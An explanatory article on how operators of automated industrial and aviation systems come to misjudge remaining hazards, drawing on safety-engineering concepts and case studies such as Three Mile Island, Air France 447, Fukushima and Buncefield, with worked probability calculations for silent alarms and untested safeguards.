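# How operators of automated systems come to believe a hazard is gone when it is not

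## What it means to misjudge a remaining hazard

People who control a process misjudge a remaining hazard when they wrongly believe it is gone or under control and act on that belief. For example, a crew might restart a machine that can still injure someone, or a manager might send people back into a building that still contains gas. Accident investigators have found this error in chemical plants, ships, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Automation matters because it puts instruments and software between people and the process. An operator who cannot see inside a tank or reactor knows its state only from the displays and from what training and experience have taught them to expect.

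### Hazard, risk and what remains

This section uses vocabulary from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards and better known as Guide 51, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether some event sets it off, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise writers to avoid the word where it adds nothing, for instance by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

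In system safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm when conditions around it are unfavourable. An open hatch in a dark corridor is a hazard even when nobody is walking there. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this idea to the public water supply in Ontario. The hazard in her analysis is the public's exposure to *E. coli* and other contaminants through drinking water, so it includes the wells, the chlorine and the people who test the samples as well as the bacteria.

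Residual hazard means what remains of a hazard after an action meant to remove or control it. Guide 51 does not define the term. Residual hazard is a fact about the plant, whereas residual risk is a judgement of probability and severity. If a crew drains a solvent tank and 200 litres stay in the bottom, those 200 litres are the residual hazard. Moving everyone out of the building lowers the risk to people but leaves the solvent in the tank.

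### Four conditions that people call "safe"

Suppose a maintenance crew is about to open a pipe that normally carries toxic gas, and the control room tells them the line is safe. The gas may be gone because someone purged the line and disconnected the supply. It may still be upstream, isolated by a steel plate bolted across the pipe. An active safeguard may be holding it back, such as a powered valve or an extraction fan that has to keep running. Or nothing may be blocking the gas, and it has stopped flowing only because the plant upstream is idle and no pressure drives it along.

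A gas detector beside the joint could read zero in all four cases, but the cases differ in what has to stay true for it to keep reading zero. If the gas and its supply are gone, no other condition has to be met. The plate protects the crew until somebody unbolts it, and the fan protects them while it has power. A quiet line protects them only until a colleague elsewhere starts a compressor, perhaps without knowing that the crew is there.

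An ISO/IEC guide ranks protective measures on similar grounds. Designers should first try to make the product inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. The guide uses this order because measures built into the design are likely to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated, and users may ignore instructions. The toxic gas release at Bhopal, India, in 1984 shows how heavily a plant can rely on the lower-ranked measures. Leveson's list of controls that did not prevent the release or limit its consequences includes refrigeration units, gauges, a vent scrubber, water spouts, a flare tower and a plate that maintenance staff did not insert.

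Confusing these conditions is one common way to misjudge a hazard. A controller who believes a hazard is gone when a safeguard is only holding it back may switch the safeguard off because it seems unnecessary.

### The control loop

A home heating system has every part of the loop that engineers use to describe control. The thermostat is the controller. It compares its goal, the temperature on the dial, with its record of the current room temperature. If the room is too cold, the controller sends a command to an actuator, the heater's switch. The switch turns on the heater, which warms the air in the room, the process being controlled. A sensor measures the change and returns feedback, which the controller uses to update its record before the cycle repeats.

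A process model is a controller's picture of the state of the process. Leveson holds that every controller, human or automated, needs one, and that it must contain the same three kinds of information: how the process variables relate to each other, what their current values are, and how the process can change state. A thermostat needs only two numbers, while an air traffic controller needs a picture of many aircraft and where each is heading. For a program, "belief" is shorthand for the values in its process model.

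Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a person directs a computer that in turn controls the process. In the inner loop, the computer commands the process and reads its sensors, often many times a second, while in the outer loop the person sets goals for the computer, watches its displays and intervenes when something looks wrong. The supervisor therefore needs a mental model of both the process and the automation, and much of the feedback about the process reaches the supervisor through the computer. Someone who understands a plant's chemistry perfectly can still misjudge a hazard there because they misunderstand what the computer is doing.

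Leveson built an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process) on these ideas. Older models explain an accident as a chain of failures. In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system, from the valve up to the regulator, did not enforce the limits that safety required, and this can happen even if no part breaks. In a handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. A soft touchdown in a crosswind left the switches that detect weight on the wheels inactive, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. They believed they were bringing the hazard, the aircraft's speed, under control, but the power drove the aircraft forward and it ran into a highway embankment.

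STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns the model into a method for finding such cases in advance. The analyst asks how each command in the loop could be unsafe. The controller might give it when it causes harm, fail to give it when safety requires it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analyst then looks for possible causes, and a false process model is a leading candidate. A controller that misjudges a remaining hazard typically stops a countermeasure too soon or orders a restart while the danger persists. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario that traditional methods found, plus others, at lower cost. This is a strong claim from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for details.

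### Where a false belief enters the loop

Operators can hold wrong beliefs before the process starts. They learn partly from training based on the designer's model, and Leveson points out that designers work with ideals and averages. A designer may assume one closing time for a valve, while real valves vary around it. A belief can also start out true and become outdated. In 1998 controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change to a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes.

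A controller who records a command as done as soon as they send it will also have a false model whenever the actuator jams or loses power. Feedback should correct the error, but it may measure the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, an indicator showed that a valve had been ordered to close, not whether it had closed.

Feedback may also be absent. Leveson and Thomas report a case from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The pedals in her flight simulator kept breaking, although they were the same parts as in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots who had already stopped kept braking, harder and longer than necessary. They erred on the safe side, but the mechanism is the same when a missing cue leads someone to stop taking precautions too early.

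Even accurate feedback has to arrive in time, and the controller has to interpret it correctly. Leveson cites the system theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The waterworks in Ontario could quickly measure leftover chlorine as a sign of possible contamination, while laboratory analysis of water samples was more accurate but took longer. Until the laboratory results arrive, any belief that the water is clean rests on the less accurate chlorine measurement. Interpretation failed on the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose attitude-control software processed an error message as flight data.

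### What counts as a misjudgement

A controller misjudges a remaining hazard when three conditions hold together: the hazard persists, the controller's process model represents it as removed or under control, and the controller acts or stops acting because of that false belief, but would not have done so with a correct one. The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 meets all three conditions. The doors through which cars drive aboard were open, the captain believed they were closed, and he ordered the ship to leave its mooring.

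Operators can misjudge a remaining hazard even when no harm follows. If the crew at the gas pipe opens the joint, falsely believing that someone has purged the line, and the compressor upstream happens to stay off, they have still misjudged the hazard. The experience also seems to confirm their method.

A crew that never knew the pipe carried gas is in a different position, because it never came to believe the gas was gone. A better search for hazards before the job would help that crew. A crew that knows gas may remain, puts on breathing apparatus and goes ahead has not misjudged the hazard either. It has accepted a risk, which ISO/IEC allow for by defining tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

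Misjudging a hazard can be hard to distinguish from knowingly accepting it when a manager signs off a "small remaining risk" based on a false report. The paperwork records that the manager accepted a risk, but the actual risk was different from the one reported. The case is still a misjudgement if the manager believed the hazard was under control and would have decided differently had they known the true state of the plant.

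### Judging the belief without hindsight

Readers of an accident report already know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Leveson, drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, lists its effects on investigators. They overestimate how likely the outcome was and simplify its causes, because they can reason backwards from the result. They give too much weight to broken rules, although everyday practice nearly always departs from written procedure, usually without trouble. They also misjudge how prominent data was to the people on duty, who saw it among everything else. The official report on the Clapham Junction railway accident in Britain warned that almost any human decision can look flawed in the "misleading light of hindsight".

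The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 illustrates the bias. The pilots wrongly took the letter R to denote the radio beacon near Cali. The official report named four causes, all failings of the crew, including that they continued the approach "despite numerous cues". It listed only as contributory factors that the flight computer had dropped intermediate waypoints from the display and that it used different names from the printed charts, though both bear directly on what the pilots could know. A jury later assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to the airline, 17 per cent to Jeppesen, which had stored the location of the Cali beacon in a different file from most others, and 8 per cent to Honeywell, which made components of the automated system. Leveson considers the percentages arbitrary and useless for preventing the next accident, but notes that the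 jury at least rejected an oversimplified account of the cause.

Investigators can use everything they have learned since an incident to establish the actual state of the plant and decide whether an operator misjudged the hazard. But to decide whether the operator should have known better, they need to consider what the operator could have known at the time from the displays, training, and any further checks possible in the minutes available. An operator who did not look at a working gauge had access to a correct reading that an operator with a faulty gauge did not. A study that leaves out what operators could have known can list who was mistaken, but it cannot explain why those operators' mistakes made sense to them at the time.

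### A reactor one hour after shutdown

Operators shut down a nuclear reactor by stopping the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. The fragments of atoms that have already split are unstable and keep giving off heat as they decay. In *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC*, Gupta and Forget (2026) put this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of total power in a running reactor, or 180 to 210 megawatts in one rated at 3,000 megawatts thermal. After shutdown, it is the main source of power in the core.

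*Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) credits the first method of estimating it to Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, who argued from the statistics of fission. The formula that carries their names is usually written as

$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} = 0.066\,\left[\,t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\,\right]$$

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Take a reactor that ran at full power for a year, so that T is 31,536,000 seconds, and look at it after one hour, when t is 3,600. The first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032, which leaves 0.163 before rounding. Multiplied by 0.066, that gives 0.0107, or about 1 per cent of full power. For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts the result is 32 megawatts, enough to boil away some 14 kilograms of water every second at atmospheric pressure.

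| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |

These are estimates. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, formulas of this type should err on the high side, by a factor of two or less, and their recommended constants vary by several per cent. It also reports an unsuccessful search for the formula in the papers by Way and Wigner that a standard handbook cites for it. *Reactor Operation Summary*, a training text, gives a figure of less than 1 per cent about an hour after shutdown. The approximate amount of heat and its slow decline are not in doubt. Between the first hour and the end of the first day, the heat falls by only a little more than half, because the short-lived fragments decay first and leave the long-lived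 ones.

A model can describe a reactor's chain reaction accurately and still be badly wrong about decay heat. Gupta and Forget examined a simplified computer model that follows 228 kinds of atom, chosen for their effect on the chain reaction, where the full version follows more than 3,800. The model was accurate for every kind of atom it contained, but it drastically underestimated decay heat because much of that heat came from the atoms it left out. An operator who considers only whether the reactor is off also leaves out decay heat.

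The cooling system is the active safeguard against decay heat. If the operator believes the heat is gone and stops the cooling, all three conditions for a misjudgement are met. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* explains that without adequate heat removal, the core temperature rises until fuel melts. The belief that the heat is gone would be hard to defend even without hindsight, because the operator can calculate the remaining heat in a minute from the recorded shutdown time and power history. It is harder to know whether water is reaching the fuel, because the operator depends on instrument readings for valves, pumps and levels.

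## Signals that report something other than the hazard

An instrument can work as designed and still leave operators with a false belief. It may show that a command was sent but not whether the equipment responded. It may measure a quantity that usually, but not always, rises and falls with the hazard. It may be operating outside the range in which its readings are valid. Or it may fall silent, and operators take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

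A proxy indication is a signal that reports a command or a related quantity instead of the hazardous state. Engineers often have to use proxies because direct measurement is impractical or takes too long, as with the water samples in Ontario. A proxy becomes dangerous when conditions change so that it no longer tracks the hazard and operators do not know this.

### A wrench and a level gauge

*Investigating Beyond the Human Machinery* (Mackenzie and Holmstrom, 2008) describes how workers at the Giant Industries refinery in Gallup, New Mexico, set out to remove a faulty pump on 8 April 2004. A shut-off valve separated the pump from a distillation tower full of flammable liquid. The refinery had replaced the valve's original gear-driven mechanism with a two-foot metal bar, called the valve wrench, and workers had come to use the bar's position as a proxy for the valve's, taking horizontal to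 mean closed and vertical to mean open. But the bar was not fixed to the valve. People often took it off to clear the walkway, and someone had probably put it back the wrong way round.

An operator saw the bar lying horizontally, concluded that the valve was closed, and locked and tagged it. The maintenance crew saw the bar, the lock and the tag, and began to unbolt the pump. Gasoline components sprayed out, and the first of several explosions followed within 45 seconds, seriously injuring four workers. The lock and tag recorded only the operator's belief, which was based on the bar, so they gave the crew no additional evidence that the valve was closed. The valve also had an accurate position indicator, but it was harder to see than the bar, and workers did not normally use it.

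The level transmitter at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, failed differently, because operators took it outside its valid range. On 23 March 2005 they overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. As Mackenzie and Holmstrom recount, flammable liquid flowed into a disposal drum and erupted from a stack open to the air. The vapour cloud exploded and killed fifteen people.

The US Chemical Safety Board's final report on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion (2007) explains why the control room display showed nothing alarming. The level transmitter covered only the bottom few feet of a tower about 170 feet tall. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a metal cylinder. Once the liquid covered the cylinder, a further rise in level could not change the reading. But as the liquid warmed, it became less dense and supported the cylinder less, so the reading drifted down. The display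 showed less than ten feet of liquid, and falling, while the actual level climbed to about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm also failed to sound. Operators would have expected a falling reading if the tower were draining, so it may have aroused less suspicion than a gauge stuck at its maximum.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Pumps drove water through the core and then to the steam generators, where it passed its heat to a second loop of water. High pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch, kept the water around the core from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, a little over half full of water with steam above, maintained that pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened. Operators could close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve stuck open.

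The accident at Three Mile Island began 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The times in this account come from the 1979 report of the President's Commission on the accident.

| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 a.m. | Pumps feeding the steam generators stop, pressure rises and the relief valve opens | Alarms begin, more than 100 within minutes |
| 8 seconds later | Control rods drop and end the chain reaction, but decay heat continues | |
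| 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open | A lamp shows that the power holding it open is off, and the crew assume it has shut |
| 48 seconds | Pressure keeps falling while the water level in the pressurizer starts to rise | |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | A few minutes later an operator cuts the flow to under 100 |
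| Between 5 and 6 minutes | Water in the reactor begins to boil | The crew drain off more water |
| 4:11 | Water collects in the sump of the containment building | An alarm sounds |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | The crew switch off all four, fearing damage |
| About 6:15 | Water is below the top of the core | |
| 6:22 | The leak through the relief valve stops | The crew close the block valve |

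The relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The lamp had worked correctly throughout, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. According to the President's Commission, the valve had stuck open about a year before, and the plant added the lamp in response.

A second proxy hid the loss of water. The control room had no gauge for the amount of water covering the core, so the crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer. That works as long as the rest of the system is full of liquid. At first the level rose because the pumps were adding more water than was escaping through the valve. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the remaining coolant heated and expanded. A few minutes later, steam began to form in the reactor itself and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising as the total amount of water fell.

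The crew also had reason to fear a high water level, because their instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, pressure becomes hard to control. Edward Frederick, the operator who reduced the emergency flow, later testified that the rising level made him think too much water was being injected.

About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have supplied three times that amount at full flow, but after the crew cut them back, they replaced less than a third of it. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had left the pumps alone. Knowing about either the open valve or the water shortage would have been enough to save the core. The crew could have closed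 the block valve if they had known the valve was open, and they would have had no reason to cut back the injection if they had known the system was short of water.

Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. Running pumps normally mean that water is flowing, but closed valves blocked both lines, and no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Two lamps on the panel did show that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The Commission judged that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

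The plant's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had already seen how the pressurizer level could mislead operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Pressure fell, the level rose, and operators interfered with the emergency injection. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core and damage the fuel. But neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plants, gave other operators clear instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island.

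It is still unclear why the crew finally closed the block valve. Leland Rogers, the supplier's representative at the site, recalled asking about it in a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Frederick once said that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Analysts even had to work out the block valve's position afterwards. The NRC's *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred March 28, 1979* infers it from changes in the pressure of the reactor building and from temperature alarms on the pipe behind the relief valve.

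Closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. The crew did not restore high injection for almost an hour, and kept it on for only 18 minutes. They restarted it at 8:26, and water did not cover the core until about 10:30. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods.

### A stall warning that stopped

The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a lamp and a level gauge, while the crew of Air France flight 447 may have been misled by silence. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012, after search teams had recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

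The BEA found that ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings differed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

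The stall warning depends on the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. The vanes need a steady airflow, so when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, the computers reject their readings and no warning sounds. This rule makes sense for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, but flight 447's measured airspeed dropped below the limit in flight. The warning, which had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, therefore stopped seconds after the captain returned from his rest. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning came back.

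A pilot who heard this pattern could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall and raising it was the cure. Many accounts of the accident assume that the crew reasoned this way, but the recorders captured only their words and control inputs. The BEA established that neither pilot mentioned the stall warning while it was sounding and that the crew never formally identified the stall, but it could only suggest why. The crew may have dismissed the warning as false after hearing brief warnings at the start of the emergency. They may also have mistaken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of excessive speed, since the pilot remarked that they seemed to be going at a crazy speed. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, may also have encouraged him to keep the nose up.

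The silence could help explain why the crew did not recover from the stall, and why the captain, who arrived just as the warning stopped, did not diagnose the problem. It cannot explain how the crew got into the stall, because the warning had already sounded for nearly a minute without the right response. Because the silence may have contributed, the BEA recommended that regulators review how the warning works in flight at very low measured speeds.

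### A dark panel at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had an emergency cooling device called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. The condenser needed no pump, but its valves had to be open. After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, operators opened and closed a valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. The tsunami then knocked out the plant's power, and the lamps that showed the valve positions went dark.

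The Japanese government's investigation committee reconstructed the failure in its interim report of December 2011. When battery power was lost, the control logic responded as it would to a broken pipe and commanded the condenser's valves to close. The condenser was barely working, if at all, but managers at the plant's emergency centre and at the company's headquarters in Tokyo believed that it was cooling the reactor. A report of steam from the condenser's vents seemed to support this belief, although a little steam could not show that the condenser was removing enough heat. That evening, a water-level gauge also indicated that the fuel was still covered. The gauge compares the water in the reactor with a reference column of water, so it reads too high when heat boils water out of that column.

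The dark lamps gave no information about the valves, so people could keep believing what they already believed about the condenser. Flight 447 was different because a stall warning is supposed to sound whenever the aircraft is stalling, so its silence usually is informative. How much a silent alarm should reassure anyone depends on how often it would have sounded if the danger were present.

### Norman's argument about feedback

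In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) attributes problems like these to poor design rather than too much automation. He argues that automation causes trouble when it gives people too little feedback and does not interact with them.

His argument starts from the control loop's need for feedback. People build their mental model of a machine from the machine itself, its surroundings and their instructions. Once they have sent a command to an automatic device, they can learn the result only from feedback.

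Automation removes much of the feedback that people used to get by doing the work. Someone who flies an aircraft by hand feels it pulling to one side, but an autopilot corrects the pull and the crew notice nothing. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, so the crew had to deal with the problem at its worst, with no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

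Norman then argues that the automation of his day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over routine work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or describe what it was doing as a colleague would. He asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. But the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

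Norman's last premise is that the same problem arises without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The captain had become incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack, but the first officer did not realise this because the captain rarely answered his calls anyway. The missing feedback in this case should have come from another person. Norman concludes that inadequate feedback is the common cause, and that designers should make automation either more intelligent, so that it can keep people informed, or less intelligent, so that people stay involved.

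The Cape Cod crash shows that people can misjudge a situation for lack of feedback even when no automation is present. It does not show that automation leaves the frequency of such errors unchanged, and three selected cases could not establish that. Some real first officers also talk less than the imagined one. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. A human colleague may give better feedback than an autopilot, but designers cannot assume that every crew will talk.

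### The objection that other instruments showed the truth

Inadequate feedback seems a poor explanation if people had the necessary information and did not use it. Three Mile Island strongly supports this objection. Reactor pressure was falling, an alarm indicated water in the sump, and temperature and pressure were rising in the containment building. The pipe carrying steam from the relief valve was also hot. Under one plant procedure, a pipe temperature of 200°F meant the valve was open. Another called for operators to close the block valve at 130°F.

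Norman accepts that information was available in his own cases. An autopilot moves the same control wheel that the pilots use, so they could in principle have seen it turning. In a 1987 incident, a plane was losing fuel from one wing while the autopilot quietly corrected the imbalance. The wheel had turned to one side, but the pilots noticed only after the second officer mentioned a strange fuel reading. Norman argues that information does not work as feedback until something brings it to the attention of the person who needs it. He wants a continual, natural flow of information about the system's state, rather than more alarms, which he considers overused and unreliable. He admits that nobody yet knew how to provide such a flow.

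A reading can exist in a control room without anyone having a fair chance to use it. This describes much of what happened at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission found that the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms among more than 100, that some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and that the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

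William Zewe, the shift supervisor, knew that the pipe was hot. He testified to the Commission that a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the logs already showed about 198°F and he could remember readings just over 200. This had made the limits in the procedures much less useful as warnings in everyday operation. He recalled a temperature of around 230°F on the day, while the recorded data reached 285°F. He attributed the extra heat to the valve having opened briefly, as it should have, and expected the pipe to take time to cool.

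That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes. A valve can heat the pipe if it is leaking, has just closed or is still open, but only an open valve would keep sending large amounts of steam into the pipe. The crew could therefore have tested their explanation by watching whether the temperature fell. The NRC's analysts, who had the whole record and did not have to run a reactor at the same time, later used alarms from the same pipe to work out when the block valve had opened and closed.

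Feedback has to attract operators' attention and also help them tell apart the explanations they are likely to consider. A direct display of the relief valve's position would have done that, while one more temperature alarm probably would not. This argument risks being impossible to refute, since anyone can call a display inadequate after an operator has misread it. A fair test would measure, before any accident, whether trained operators can use the display to tell an open valve from a closed one in the time they would have. Even an explicit warning may fail. On Flight 447, a spoken stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and the crew did not act on it.

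Norman later described his argument differently. In an essay on self-driving cars, he recalled arguing that automation was most dangerous when it did nearly all of the work, because the people supervising it would become complacent. The 1989 paper had put more emphasis on what the machine fails to show than on complacency. The two problems need different remedies, because a better display cannot help a supervisor who has stopped looking at it.

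## What a silent alarm or a passed check is worth

When a gas detector stays silent, a leak is less likely but not ruled out. How much less likely depends on how probable the leak was beforehand, how often the detector misses real leaks, and how often it goes off when there is no leak. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines these three numbers.

Suppose a crew has repaired a leaking valve without finding out exactly why it leaked, and repairs of this kind fail half the time. The detector beside the valve misses one leak in five and gives a false alarm at one tight valve in twenty. After 1,000 such repairs, 500 valves still leak. The detector goes off at 400 of them and stays silent at 100. Of the 500 tight valves, it goes off at 25 and stays silent at 475. The detector is therefore silent at 575 valves, and 100 of these, or 17 per cent, are still leaking.

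In general, if p is the probability of the hazard before the check, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that the hazard remains after a check finds nothing is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the probability of silence with the hazard present, and the denominator is the total probability of silence. With p = 0.5, m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the probability that the hazard is present despite the silence is 0.1 / 0.575, or about 0.17. Silence from the same detector can be much more or less reassuring if the starting probability changes.

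| Probability of a leak before the check | After one silent check | After two independent silent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 65% | 29% |

A crew that has probably failed to fix the valve should still expect a leak after one silent check. The formula also covers an alarm that cannot sound. Its miss rate is 1 and its false-alarm rate is 0, so its silence leaves the probability of a hazard unchanged. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 could not sound when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots.

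Usually nobody knows for certain whether an alarm is working. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the detector beside the valve is not working, its overall miss rate rises from 20 to 44 per cent, and the probability of a leak when it stays silent rises from 17 to 31 per cent.

Alarms also fell silent after an attempted repair at Wenzhou, China, on 23 July 2011. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) recounts that lightning had damaged the equipment that detects trains. A maintenance engineer found numerous alarms in the station's machine room and tried to replace the defective devices, and the alarms disappeared. But the control system still could not detect a train that had stopped on the line. Another high-speed train ran into it about an hour after the lightning, and 40 people died.

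### Checks that share a blind spot

A second silent check cuts the probability of a leak from 17 to 4 per cent only if it is independent of the first, meaning that when a leak is present, the second check is no more likely to miss it because the first one did. A different kind of test, such as pressurising the pipe and watching for a drop, might be nearly independent.

A second detector of the same make, mounted in the same draught, might miss exactly the leaks that the first one missed. If it always repeats the first result, the probability of a leak stays at 17 per cent, however many such detectors the crew adds. Most real pairs of checks fall between this extreme and full independence. If the second detector misses 60 per cent of the leaks that the first one missed, instead of 20 per cent, about 12 per cent of the cases where both stay silent are leaks.

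When several safeguards or checks fail for one shared reason, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures can undermine a reassuring calculation. Two safeguards that each fail on 1 per cent of occasions should fail together once in 10,000 if they are independent. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 900. The shared cause may be a power supply or a sensor, but it may also be a maintenance contractor or a wrong drawing.

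### Safeguards that nobody tests

A shutdown valve or high-level alarm can spend years on standby. If it breaks during that time, the plant runs as before and nobody notices. Engineers express this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard will not work when it is needed.

Suppose such hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ. The chance that the safeguard has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval T between tests gives

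$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The approximation holds when λT is small. A fault is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. At a rate of 0.02 a year, or one fault in fifty years, a safeguard tested yearly has an average chance of failure on demand of about 1 per cent. Over ten years without a test, the average is about 9 per cent, and the chance reaches 18 per cent by the end of the tenth year. People may trust the safeguard more after ten quiet years, even though the chance that it still works has fallen throughout that time.

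The formula holds only if each test finds every fault and leaves the equipment working. If one yearly test in ten leaves the safeguard disabled until the next test, the average chance of failure on demand is about 11 per cent, which is higher than the average over ten years without any test.

### Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, could hold 6 million litres of petrol and had two protections against overfilling. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms at successive heights. Above them, an independent high-level switch was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by two British regulators acting as the Competent Authority, explains how both protections failed.

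Petrol began to flow into the tank at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, showing a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none could sound. The high-level switch did not respond either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

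The supervisors were used to relying on the alarms, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows on their only display screen, so they were treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the tank was not too full. With the gauge stuck and the switch disabled, the alarms would have stayed silent however full the tank was.

The gauge had shown plenty of signs that it was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since 31 August, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody properly identified the cause. The defects log did not record these failures, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE),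 staff had given up logging the regular faults.

Tests of the high-level switch, by contrast, gave too much reassurance. Motherwell had installed the switch in July 2004. To test it, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm circuit as if the tank were full. The lever then had to be returned to the horizontal and padlocked there, because any lower position disabled the switch. The manufacturer had not explained this, and Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay too low after a test or drop later, so a technician could watch the alarm work, record a pass and leave the tank unprotected. IChemE adds that operating staff disagreed with the maintenance tests and did not believe the switch worked.

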